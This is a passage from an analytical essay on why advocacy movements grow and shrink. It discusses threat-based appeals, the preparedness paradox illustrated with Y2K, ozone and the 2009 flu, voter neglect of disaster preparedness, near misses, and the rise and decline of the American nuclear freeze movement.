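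Miller and Krosnick's case for threat rests more on earlier surveys about the environment and gun control, which they carried out with two colleagues. In those surveys, threat increased donations, especially among people who had higher incomes or cared more about the issue, and opportunity had no reliable effect. But the surveys asked people about past gifts or their willingness to give in future, and stated intentions are a poor guide to behavior. Mann, Arceneaux and Nickerson call the wider evidence on negative messages mixed. Dozens of studies of negative campaign advertising have found effects ranging from lower to higher turnout, and more recent field experiments with voters show little difference between negative and positive messages.

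The experiment also tested only whether people would join. NARAL had already sent these women many appeals, and Miller and Krosnick wonder whether "threat fatigue" had set in. They propose, but did not test, that alarm may recruit members but do little to keep them active, since a group that announces an emergency every month starts to look either manipulative or ineffective.

### Membership over the years

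*The Political Economy of Group Membership* (Hansen 1985) tracked membership in the Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters and the Home Builders over time. Olson had argued that people need private benefits to join a group, because they can enjoy a favorable policy without paying dues. Hansen predicted that the policy itself would matter more to potential members in threatening times, and his analysis supported this. But he used total membership, so he couldn't tell whether threat brought in new members or kept existing ones from leaving.

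American environmental groups are the usual example of advocacy groups gaining members under a hostile president. The Sierra Club's membership roughly doubled in the first half of the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan's first interior secretary, James Watt, was pushing to open more public land to drilling and mining. Several large groups then shrank in the early 1990s, and one common explanation is that supporters trusted Bill Clinton's administration to protect the environment. This would fit the finding that Americans want less additional social spending under a Democratic president. But some of the losses began before Clinton took office, around the time of a recession, and the groups' heavy use of direct mail in the 1980s had probably recruited many people with weak ties to the cause. Hostile presidents may well help recruitment, but their effect can't be separated from these other factors here.

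Other researchers have studied where groups form. Nella Van Dyke and Sarah Soule (2002) linked right-wing organizing in the United States to unemployment and the loss of industry, so the threat account isn't limited to progressive causes. Erik Johnson and Scott Frickel (2011) studied the founding of national environmental organizations and what they call ecological threat, the harm that environmental damage causes to ecosystems, health and society. Almeida counts both among the studies in which worsening conditions drive mobilization. But a few determined people can found an organization, so these studies offer little evidence about whether thousands of members will keep paying dues.

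### Dangers that nobody has seen

Most of this evidence concerns threats that people can recognize, such as a bill in Congress or a factory closing. A nuclear war or an AI system that escapes human control would be far worse, but such a catastrophe has never happened and may never happen, and people see almost no sign of it in daily life. Almeida notes that threats are especially potent when they disrupt people's routines, but a catastrophic risk may not disrupt them until the catastrophe happens.

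The size of a harm may not make up for its low probability in moving people to act, even though a 1 percent chance of losing everything is a large expected loss. Tilly suggested that groups reach the limit of the action they can organize well before a threat amounts to annihilation. Telling people that a danger could kill everyone, rather than several million, may therefore add very little to their response. Tilly also thought groups respond less to their general condition than to a specific opponent making a specific claim against them, and a diffuse risk doesn't always involve such an opponent.

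The history of nuclear protest fits this fairly well. The sociologist David S. Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, argues that an issue's prominence need not match its urgency. The Doomsday Clock, which atomic scientists use to show how close they think the world is to catastrophe, stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991 and 90 seconds in 2023. Yet in August 2023, with a major film about Robert Oppenheimer in cinemas, a march to a nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, seems to have drawn only a couple of dozen people. The clock reflects the scientists' judgment rather than a measured probability, but if people simply reacted to what experts feared, a change that large should have produced a bigger response.

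Mass protest has tended to follow more visible developments. Meyer's examples include fallout from weapons tests, plans to evacuate cities and the collapse of arms talks, usually when experts had lost confidence in official policy and turned to the public for help. Fear could also work against the movement. The first wave of concern after 1945 lasted only a few years, until people in the West feared the Soviet Union more than nuclear war.

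Climate change is the main counterexample. It is gradual and global, and its worst effects are still to come, yet up to 400,000 people marched in New York in September 2014, with more than 2,000 other events around the world. However, people can already see floods and heat waves, which makes it easier to mobilize them than it would be against an invisible danger. Almeida thinks slow threats can produce movements when activists convince people that a sustained campaign is the best way to reduce the harm.

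### Fear, efficacy and hope

Frightening messages can weaken efficacy, the belief that one can do something about a problem. Suppose a leaflet persuades readers that the chance of a disaster is 50 percent rather than 10, but also leads them to think protest could cut that risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, rather than the full point they previously assumed. They are now more afraid but have only a tenth as much reason to act. Cruz Nichols, who studied political messages to Latinos about immigration, argues that threat is sometimes immobilizing because it leaves people feeling less equipped to respond.

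However, in research that Miller and Krosnick cite, people whom a candidate made anxious were more likely to become politically active. Miller also found that recognizing a policy threat affected behavior independently of anxiety. A supporter may therefore renew her membership each year because she expects a bad law, even if she isn't frightened, and that expectation seems easier to sustain than alarm.

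Faith in the authorities can also end a campaign. Meyer argues that nuclear protest declines when political institutions appear able to manage the danger, even if they haven't removed it. People have no reason to march if they think the problem is hopeless or that officials have it under control. A movement therefore needs supporters to believe that the danger can be controlled and that nobody is controlling it properly yet. A partial win undermines the second belief, and a campaign that responds by describing the danger as overwhelming may make supporters doubt that it can be controlled.

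A positive goal might keep members longer. When developers lost interest in the hypothetical forest, nearly all of supporters' remaining reason to act came from the land they still hoped to protect. By similar logic, The Advocate expected gay-rights groups with broader aims to keep their donors after the marriage ruling. The Ohio postcards suggest that hope can prompt a small, easy action, but signing a card is weak evidence that someone would pay dues for ten years. A positive goal also stops motivating people once the movement reaches it, and if the goal is too remote, people may think it has almost no chance.

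An opportunity can also be harder to agree on than a threat. Some campaigners against antiballistic missiles, which were meant to shoot down incoming warheads, wanted to preserve the deterrent value of offensive weapons. Others hoped that stopping the missiles would be a step toward ending the arms race. The two groups could campaign together even though they could not have agreed on what should replace the missiles.

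## Why averted disasters look like false alarms

People who support a movement out of fear will keep supporting it only while they believe the danger exists, and successful prevention removes the most obvious sign of that danger. In the preparedness paradox, people take precautions, little harm follows, and the lack of harm persuades them that the precautions were unnecessary. A campaign that helped prevent a disaster can then seem to have raised a false alarm.

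Sometimes a campaign really does raise a false alarm, warning of a danger that doesn't exist. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an army base in New Jersey, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. It also never came to countries that had vaccinated nobody, so the vaccine can't have been what prevented it.

The preparedness paradox also differs from the prevention paradox, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981. Rose pointed out that a measure can help a population a great deal while doing very little for each person who adopts it. Suppose a million people change their diet and each cuts their chance of a heart attack from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. They will have 1,000 fewer heart attacks, but 999 out of every 1,000 dieters will have gained nothing. Researchers can measure that benefit by comparing large groups,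 whereas after an averted disaster it is often unclear whether there was any benefit.

### What a quiet outcome should do to belief

If nothing bad happens after a precaution, either the precaution prevented a disaster, there was no danger, or the danger was real and everyone got lucky. The more the precaution could have helped, the less an observer should lower her estimate of the danger.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a danger is real. If it is real and nobody acts, it causes harm 80 percent of the time. In 100 such cases without any precaution, 24 of the 30 real dangers would cause harm and 6 would pass by luck. The other 70 dangers, which aren't real, would cause none, so 76 cases would end without harm. An observer who sees no harm and ignores the precaution should therefore lower her estimate to 6 in 76, or about 8 percent.

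But if the precaution removes 90 percent of the risk, a real danger causes harm only 8 percent of the time (a tenth of 80 percent) and passes without harm 92 percent of the time. On average, 27.6 of the 30 real dangers would pass without harm, out of 97.6 harmless outcomes in total. The right estimate is 27.6 divided by 97.6, or about 28 percent, so she should hardly have changed her mind.

The same calculation works for any figures:

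belief after a quiet outcome = (p × q) ÷ (p × q + 1 − p)

Here p is the prior probability that the danger is real, and q is the probability that a real danger does no harm when the precaution is taken.

| Share of the risk that the precaution removes | Chance that a real danger does no harm (q) | Belief after a quiet outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| 25% | 40% | 15% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% |
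| 90% | 92% | 28% |
| All | 100% | 30% |

The mistake matters most when somebody proposes to end the precaution. An observer whose estimate has dropped to 8 percent would put the chance of harm without the precaution at about 6 percent (80 percent of 8), but the right figure is about 23 percent.

Belief in the danger never rises in the last column. Even when a precaution works perfectly, a quiet outcome leaves the observer's belief unchanged, so campaigners can't cite it as proof that they were right. If the danger recurs each year with the same odds, five quiet years should lower the careful observer's estimate from 30 percent to about 22, while an observer who ignores the precaution will put the danger at about one in 7,000.

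Campaigners who say a disaster was averted have a reason to exaggerate how much of the risk the response removed, so that estimate is the weak point in their defense. An article published by AIHA, an American association for workplace health specialists, alludes to the joke about someone who snaps his fingers to keep elephants away and takes the absence of elephants as proof that it works. Before calling a past warning about a virus or AI a false alarm, it helps to ask what people did in response and how much that could have achieved.

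### Y2K and the countries that did little

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent the late 1990s repairing them, and very little went wrong when the date arrived. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem put American spending at about $100 billion and judged it necessary. John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House effort, said in an interview in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that the smooth date change showed the repairs had worked.

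In a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers in 2000, 63 percent thought Y2K had been mostly hype. John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had predicted beforehand that little would happen, cites that survey in *The Y2K scare* (2004), which makes the fullest case for the sceptics.

His main evidence is that places that made fewer repairs did not suffer more, although they should have if repairs had prevented a disaster. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Italian repairs covered only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. In September 1999 the Senate committee was especially worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. None of the three had serious disruption, and neither did the many small American firms that fixed problems only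 as they appeared. A quiet outcome is much stronger evidence against the danger where people took few precautions than where they took many.

One reply is that less prepared countries depended less on computers. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000), a trade article, made this point about developing countries, Russia and Eastern Europe. Quiggin accepts that this may be true of very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, and adds that countries with older machines should have had more of the faulty code.

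The Senate committee admitted that it was "somewhat surprising" how little had gone wrong abroad, and offered other explanations. Countries that started late had copied methods from those that were ahead, and multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare. Quiggin answers that Australia could then have waited and copied too, though some country had to go first. The committee also noted that most fixes abroad were temporary, with technicians setting the computer's clock back. This suggests that those machines did have the bug and that a cheap fix was enough, at least for a while.

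Quiggin also thinks there was enough evidence by mid-1999 to justify spending less. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would come in 1999, as financial systems began handling dates in 2000, and nearly all the rest during 2000. That implies about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, he argues, the best forecast for 2000 was also zero. This is too confident, because even if the expected number had been one in 1999 and two in 2000, there would have been about a 37 percent chance of none in 1999. Tests of embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts, provided stronger evidence. Late in 1999 they indicated a failure rate of 0.001 percent, compared with earlier forecasts of 2 to 3 percent.

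The date change did disrupt an American spy satellite system and delay some Medicare payments. Defenders of the repairs also cited a state that had left three computers unrepaired, all of which shut down. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, told the Senate that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to report problems, according to Deseret News. His committee found 32 countries that had reported no incidents to the official international center, although news services had found many in some of them. People could hardly have hidden a national blackout this way, though they could have hidden many small faults.

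The comparison with Italy can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything, because Italy did repair some critical systems. It does suggest that the extra spending on checking every ordinary system in advance achieved much less than its supporters claimed. Y2K was probably a real but exaggerated danger, and people who dismiss it as all hype overlook the repairs that were worth making.

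### Ozone, where scientists could measure the danger

The evidence for ozone depletion is much better. CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this in 1974. In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply each spring, and aircraft measurements in 1987 linked the loss to chlorine. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that September and later tightened it into a near-total ban on CFCs.

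Scientists can measure each step between CFC emissions and the harm they cause. Chlorine in the lower atmosphere peaked in the early 1990s and then fell, as chemists had predicted if production stopped. Researchers also used models tested against those measurements to estimate what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year. The simulated world had lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and about two thirds by 2065.

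The simulation is stronger evidence of the danger than of how much the treaty did to avert it. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and growing damage would probably have led other governments to act even without a treaty. But evidence gathered beforehand can still justify belief in the danger after a quiet outcome. An observer who was 99 percent sure of the danger because she had seen the chlorine measurements would still be about 95 percent sure afterward, even if she took no account of the precaution.

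Measurement also helps after a win, because it can give regulators evidence to act on before people notice any harm. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that CFC-11, one of the banned gases, was declining more slowly than expected. Other researchers traced much of the excess CFC-11 to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

### The flu pandemic that was milder than feared

The World Health Organization declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 influenza virus in June 2009. British planners prepared for as many as 65,000 deaths in a reasonable worst case. Britain recorded fewer than 500, after spending about £1.2 billion on its response.

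Inquiries the following year disagreed about what this meant. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe said governments had wasted large sums and caused unjustified fear, and it questioned the influence of drug companies. A British review led by Deirdre Hine found the national response proportionate and effective. In 2011, a committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg that had reviewed the WHO's conduct criticized the agency's secrecy about its advisers but found no evidence of wrongdoing. It also concluded that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic.

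Prevention explains little of the gap between forecast and outcome. In the United States, the vaccine was not widely available until around the peak of the autumn wave. About 12,500 Americans died, and a 2013 study published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that vaccination had prevented another 200 to 500 deaths, a reduction of roughly 2 to 4 percent. Other measures may have helped, but the outcome was milder than forecast mainly because the virus was less deadly than planners had feared and many older people already had some immunity.

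The 2009 swine flu pandemic was a real danger, though planners overestimated its severity. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, but most victims were never tested. A 2012 study led by Fatimah Dawood estimated that between about 150,000 and 575,000 people died. Preparing for a worse virus could still have been sensible, since nobody knew in the early weeks how severe it would be.

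### What voters reward

Officials who prevent disasters, like campaigners, struggle to get credit for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential votes from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending won the president's party about one extra vote for every $27,000. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote.

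Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented, on average, more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total, though the next project might save less. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief but only $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra found more support for the explanation that voters reward payments to themselves than for their other suggestion, that voters overlook harm that didn't happen. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no detectable votes, although residents could see its results. The data were insufficient to decide between the two explanations, because only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals.

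Surveys suggest that voters are less hostile to prevention than the election results imply. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes 2022 research that found more public interest in preparedness than experts had assumed. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study that traced opposition to poor information about the benefits of preparedness rather than inexperience with disasters. But people can tell a researcher that flood defenses are a good idea and still not think of them when they vote.

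Even a catastrophe may hold the public's attention only briefly. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put levees and other flood defenses among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there ranked hurricane protection as their top concern. Counting one choice instead of two may explain part of the drop, but probably not most of it.

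### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. The six real dangers that passed by luck in the earlier example were near misses. Such events ought to alarm people, but *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers judge them as successes and so feel safer. The paper distinguishes how risky a situation feels from its calculated risk.

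Suppose a storm has a 30 percent chance of flooding a house and causing $50,000 of damage. A barrier that would prevent the flood costs $10,000, which is worth paying because the expected damage is $15,000. The storm misses, and the owner comes to feel that such storms flood the house only 10 percent of the time. The expected damage now seems to be $5,000, so she decides against the barrier before the next storm, although the odds have not changed.

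*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied risky decisions in three settings: a household facing a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the next danger and took more risks. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to protect themselves. According to AIHA, people find near misses reassuring much more often than alarming, and safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely treat them as warnings.

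Feeling safer can be reasonable. The homeowner was wrong to feel safer because she knew the odds of a flood. If she hadn't known how often such storms cause floods, her dry house would have been some evidence that they seldom do.

### How prevention becomes visible

A comparison group is usually the most persuasive evidence that a precaution worked, but it can overstate or understate the benefit. A precaution can look useless if the unprepared places were less exposed to the danger. Protection can also spread to people who did nothing, as when vaccinated neighbors keep a disease away from an unvaccinated child, which hides the benefit. There may be no comparison group for a danger that threatens the whole world at once.

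Measurements of a precursor, such as chlorine in the atmosphere, can show that a danger is growing or shrinking before anyone gets hurt. They are useful only if the precursor closely tracks the harm. For example, the number of nuclear warheads can fall by half without reducing the chance that a faulty warning sets off a war. A campaign that has taught its supporters to judge the danger by the warhead count will then have trouble explaining why they should stay.

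Documented near misses are the most vivid evidence and perhaps the easiest to misuse. Campaigners can pick the most frightening ones, and the number on record may rise only because people have started reporting them. The same event can also support opposite conclusions. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a mistake. His decision can be read as a human safeguard working or as luck in who was on duty. The public did not hear about it until the 1990s, so the peace movement of the 1980s could not use it.

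Writing forecasts down beforehand helps with all three kinds of evidence, because it makes a quiet outcome harder to reinterpret afterwards. Quiggin complains that Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on Y2K and followed it with a 17-page report, with no attempt to weigh costs against benefits. A campaign could state what it expects to happen with and without the precaution, and where the difference should appear first. The campaign would risk embarrassment, as the Senate committee did when it named Italy, but that failed prediction is one of the main reasons we can now tell how much of the Y2K danger was real.

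## The nuclear freeze movement after 1982

American antinuclear groups had already seen one movement shrink after a treaty. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout from such tests had alarmed people since the mid-1950s. The treaty's parties stopped testing in the open air, but France and China did not join and still conducted such tests. The treaty also allowed its parties to test underground and to build as many weapons as they liked. According to Meyer, the number of nuclear tests rose after the treaty was ratified.

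The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, had campaigned for a test ban since 1957. PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* describes how SANE's co-chair, Norman Cousins, shuttled between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and helped write the speech that got negotiations started. SANE could fairly claim a partial win, but Kleidman's *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, a comparison of three American peace campaigns, reports that contributions stopped almost completely after ratification. At its height SANE had about 175 local chapters, of which a handful survived, along with a few paid staff.

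The historian Paul Boyer dated the long quiet that followed from 1963 to 1980. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), he considered whether Americans had been right to relax. Foreign Policy In Focus' *When the Left Turned Its Back on Nuclear Disarmament* quotes his view that the "most reassuring answer" would be that the threat really had diminished. Those years brought more treaties, including one against the spread of nuclear weapons and one limiting long-range missiles. But Boyer contrasted the treaties with the weapons themselves, which kept multiplying. Speaking to Studio C Chicago, he pointed to the 1963 treaty and the talks and agreements that followed it. Some people objected at the time, including a critic in The New York Review of Books who in 1970 called disarmament negotiations "a theater of delusion" and gave the test ban as the outstanding example.

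The treaty was one of several reasons for the decline. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* also mentions exhaustion after a decade of campaigning, better relations with Moscow, and the Vietnam War, which drew activists away. Many people kept protesting after the treaty, and antinuclear marches around the world drew about half a million people in 1964, up from 200,000 in 1962. SANE's lost income is the best evidence that the treaty contributed to the decline. If donors left as soon as Kleidman implies, Vietnam can't be the main explanation, because the large American escalation there began only in 1965.

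### From a single demand to eleven million votes

By the end of the 1970s the Vietnam War was over, relations with Moscow were worsening, and fears about nuclear power plants had brought new people into antinuclear politics. Randall Forsberg, a young defense researcher, thought the peace groups needed one attainable demand. Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* how she told a meeting of activists in December 1979 that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both superpowers to stop, not just the United States. Four organizations published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. It proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Their arsenals were roughly equal, so neither side would fall behind, and reductions could come later.

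Forsberg and a fellow activist drew up a plan that ran to 1984. The campaign would win over peace groups first, then churches, unions and other large organizations, then the general public, and would enter electoral politics last. Cortright (2024) writes in *Peace Movements and Policy* that, according to the campaign's original strategy document, entering national politics too early would do more harm than good.

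Local supporters moved faster than the campaign had planned. In November 1980, before the campaign had a national office, they put the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts and won in 59 of 62 towns. The same region supported Ronald Reagan for president, though he wanted a large nuclear buildup. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. On June 12, nearly a million people joined an antinuclear rally in New York, the largest political rally the country had seen. That fall, ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, with about a third of the American electorate, voted on a freeze. It lost in only one state and three localities, and by Cortright's count it won more than 11 million votes. Polls in 1982 and 1983 found about 72 percent of Americans in favor and 20 percent against.

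Kleidman estimates that the movement had 45,000 to 72,000 active local volunteers in 1,800 chapters, less than 1 percent of the number who voted for the freeze. The national organization, the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, grew to 25 paid staff and a budget of about $1.3 million a year. Local and state chapters hired the equivalent of another 55 full-time workers.

### What the movement got

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution in favor of one, but the Republican majority in the Senate defeated a similar resolution. Later that month, the House voted to release money for testing the MX, a new long-range missile. The House resolution was an unusually clear symbolic concession, because a member could support the freeze and still vote to fund one of the weapons it was meant to stop.

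The Reagan administration fought the movement while borrowing from it. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that he had chaired a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies whose members were to travel the country speaking against the freeze. Reagan said that foreign agents had helped instigate the movement, although an FBI report found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated it. Early in his presidency, his administration had talked of being able to "prevail" in a nuclear war. But in April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

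Reagan could also offer alternatives to a freeze. His negotiators had opened talks with the Soviet Union on European missiles in late 1981 and on long-range weapons in mid-1982, so he could say that he was seeking reductions and not just a halt. In March 1983, six weeks before the House vote, he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program on shooting down incoming missiles. He hoped it would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Many scientists doubted it could work, and even its supporters expected the research to take many years, but it gave people who feared nuclear war something else to hope for.

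In 1984 the Democratic Party put the freeze in its platform and nominated Walter Mondale, who supported it. Reagan beat him in 49 states.

### How politicians took over the demand

Meyer (1993), in *Peace Protest and Policy*, asks why the number of people protesting against American nuclear policy rose and fell enormously over four decades while the policy itself stayed fairly stable. The weapons were there throughout, so their existence can't explain the swings, and Meyer looks instead at how protest interacts with government. Meyer (1993), in *Institutionalizing Dissent*, applies this approach to the end of the freeze movement and traces the way American institutions cope with dissent back to James Madison, a principal author of the Constitution.

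Under Reagan, many officials and scientists who favored arms control were losing the argument inside the government, so they took it to the public. Organizers then needed a demand that would fit on a placard, and the freeze was simple enough for pacifists who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons to march alongside former officials who mostly wanted to return to ordinary arms control.

The freeze proposal's popularity attracted politicians. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced their freeze resolution in March 1982, well before the campaign had planned to enter national politics. Cortright argues that activists could not then stand aside and let legislators speak for their issue. They began lobbying Congress, and the campaign expanded its Washington office with money it might have spent on more field organizers. The movement's success now depended on a vote in Congress and then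 on a presidential election, and it could lose either one in a single day.

By mid-1983 the president had softened his language and the House had passed a freeze resolution. In Meyer's view, another march looks less urgent when officials seem able to manage the danger. People who had wanted a return to normal arms control could feel that they were getting it. Those who wanted disarmament were still dissatisfied, but there were too few of them to hold another rally the size of the one in Central Park.

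The timing only partly fits this account. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the first of NATO's new missiles arrived in Western Europe, and talks did not resume until March 1985. In January 1984 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock at three minutes to midnight, the closest it had been since 1960. If supporters had been responding to the negotiations, the movement should have grown that year, but it lost momentum. Meyer's explanation holds up better if the election absorbed supporters. Working for Mondale was the obvious way to pursue a freeze in 1984, and after he lost, supporters had no clear next step.

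A history published by Macmillan argues that the freeze movement's lack of a militant wing, able to take direct action when necessary, made it easier for politicians to co-opt the movement and make smaller concessions. The test ban campaign offers a rough comparison because it had such a wing. Members of the Committee for Nonviolent Action sailed into the Pacific test zone and blockaded missile sites. That campaign won a treaty and the freeze did not, so the argument about concessions may have some merit. But SANE still lost its donors afterward, so having a militant wing does not necessarily prevent demobilization.

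### A national office with no dues

Kleidman pays more attention to how the campaign was organized. Local groups could call themselves part of the freeze without paying dues or formally affiliating. This helped the movement grow very quickly, but it left the national office with no reliable income. Some chapters could not or would not send money, and the office could not punish them. It depended on foundations and wealthy individuals, most of whom had not previously supported peace groups. They started giving after the campaign had taken off, and their contributions fell dramatically after 1984. The national office then had less money to help local groups just when they needed a new plan.

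Outside money helped volunteers while it lasted by paying for traveling organizers, training and mailings. Kleidman cites critics who argue that it also made the campaign more cautious, since some donors had ties to the Democratic Party or to businesses that Reagan's policies had hurt. He thinks it had both effects, which seems right. If the campaign had refused the money, it might have kept its independence, but it would have been smaller.

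Kleidman also reports the arguments of sympathetic critics, who say that the staff gave too little leadership after the setbacks of 1983 and 1984 and in effect handed the campaign to politicians. Pam Solo, a key staff member, later wrote about power struggles, a faltering educational strategy, and too many possible activities with too little direction. These faults were real, but many growing organizations have them. They explain why the campaign coped badly with defeat better than why its support fell.

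Loose organization also had an advantage. Many chapters stayed strong after the national office began to shrink, and some gained volunteers and paid staff. The Emergency Peace Campaign of the 1930s, which Kleidman also studied, had been run tightly from the top. Its local chapters, most of them just one or two people, all disappeared when the national office closed. The freeze's national budget in 1985 made the whole movement look weaker than it was.

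### The argument over influence

Wittner and Cortright both think the usual story of failure leaves out the most important part, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, eliminating all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, including those that millions of Europeans had marched against. Cortright, who directed SANE during the freeze years, went to a conference of the German Greens that year and found them glum. They had failed to keep NATO's missiles out in 1983 and could not see the treaty as their achievement. He told them to celebrate it, because protesters had called on their placards for getting rid of the missiles on both sides.

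But Reagan had proposed the same "zero option" in November 1981, and supporters of the NATO missiles also claim credit for the treaty, arguing that Moscow agreed to give up its missiles only after NATO had deployed its own. Some historians credit Reagan's personal wish to abolish nuclear weapons. Wittner's best evidence comes from the officials involved. McFarlane said the White House had feared that the freeze could weaken congressional support for new weapons and hurt Reagan in the 1984 election. George Shultz, the secretary of state, recalled Reagan saying in the fall of 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner adds that Gorbachev often met Western antinuclear campaigners and said he had drawn on their ideas.

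This makes it likely that the movement pushed Reagan toward negotiation, at least in what he said. It is much harder to tell how much the movement shaped the treaty four years later. Wittner goes too far when he writes that the freeze campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s. By then both countries had stopped testing and were cutting their arsenals, but the US Navy was still putting new Trident II missiles on its submarines. The changes also came roughly ten years after the campaign asked for them, as the Soviet Union was collapsing.

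Cortright also disputes the historian Henry Maar's claim that Reagan's 1984 victory did "irreparable damage" to the freeze campaign. He replies that activists turned to lobbying and won important limits on weapons. Congress held the MX to 50 missiles, half of what Reagan had asked for, and eventually cut off money for nuclear tests. The two accounts are compatible, because political pressure can outlast a fall in membership. Lobbying needs fewer people than a march does, and the lobbyists could still draw on the reputation the movement had gained in 1982, which would have been much harder to build in 1986.

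### Two declines

The movement began to shrink well before the Cold War ended. Press coverage fell rapidly after 1983, and foundation money after 1984. The *Grassroots Peace Directory*, a national list of peace groups, had 8,800 entries in its 1986 edition and 7,700 in 1987, a fall of 12.5 percent. The 1987 edition came out before the INF Treaty was signed and two years before the Berlin Wall opened. There had been some progress toward arms control by then, including two meetings between Reagan and Gorbachev, but the United States and the Soviet Union still had enormous arsenals. The early decline therefore looks like the result of a symbolic concession and an electoral defeat, much more than of a safer world.

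The second decline, which came as the danger itself seemed to recede, is better documented. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* drew on surveys of peace groups from 1988 and 1992, which Colwell and Bond (1994) describe in *American Peace Movement Organizations*. The researchers sampled from the 1987 directory, writing to all 492 eligible groups with reported budgets of at least $30,000 a year and to a random 5 percent of the roughly 7,200 others. Excluding groups whose letters were returned undelivered, 56 percent of the larger groups and 43 percent of the smaller ones replied, 411 in all. A check against the directory found few differences between the groups that replied and those that did not.

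Four years later, the researchers confirmed that 57 of the 411 groups had closed or stopped working for peace. They could not reach another 33 by mail or telephone and presumed that these had closed. The combined loss was 22 percent, but the published counts imply that it was 14 percent among larger groups (39 of 272) and 37 percent among smaller ones (51 of 139). Since small groups made up over nine tenths of the directory, the movement as a whole probably lost about 35 percent of its organizations in four years. That estimate assumes that every group the researchers could not reach had closed.

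Of the remaining 321 groups, 246 answered the second survey. The typical group had changed as follows:

| | Larger groups, 1988 | Larger groups, 1992 | Smaller groups, 1988 | Smaller groups, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median members | 1,500 | 1,000 | 63 | 45 |
| Median yearly spending | $85,000 | $110,700 | $6,250 | $2,800 |
| Had paid staff | 93% | 83% | 30% | 33% |
| Had a governing board | 94% | 66% | 55% | 33% |

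The larger groups appear to have lost a third of their members but spent more. Most of the increase was inflation. At the 5 percent annual rate Colwell and Bond assume, $85,000 in 1988 was equivalent to about $103,000 in 1992. The rest may reflect which groups survived to answer, since the median budget rises when the poorest groups close, even if no surviving group raises more money. Among smaller groups, median spending fell by 55 percent before adjusting for inflation.

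Foundation money mattered mainly to groups that were already fairly large. In 1992, 64 percent of the larger groups received some, compared with 16 percent of the smaller ones. Gifts and bequests from individuals were more common in both, at 85 and 57 percent. Foundations' loss of interest in nuclear weapons would therefore have mostly hurt the bigger organizations with offices and staff. The typical small group had never had a foundation grant and depended on the enthusiasm of a few dozen people.

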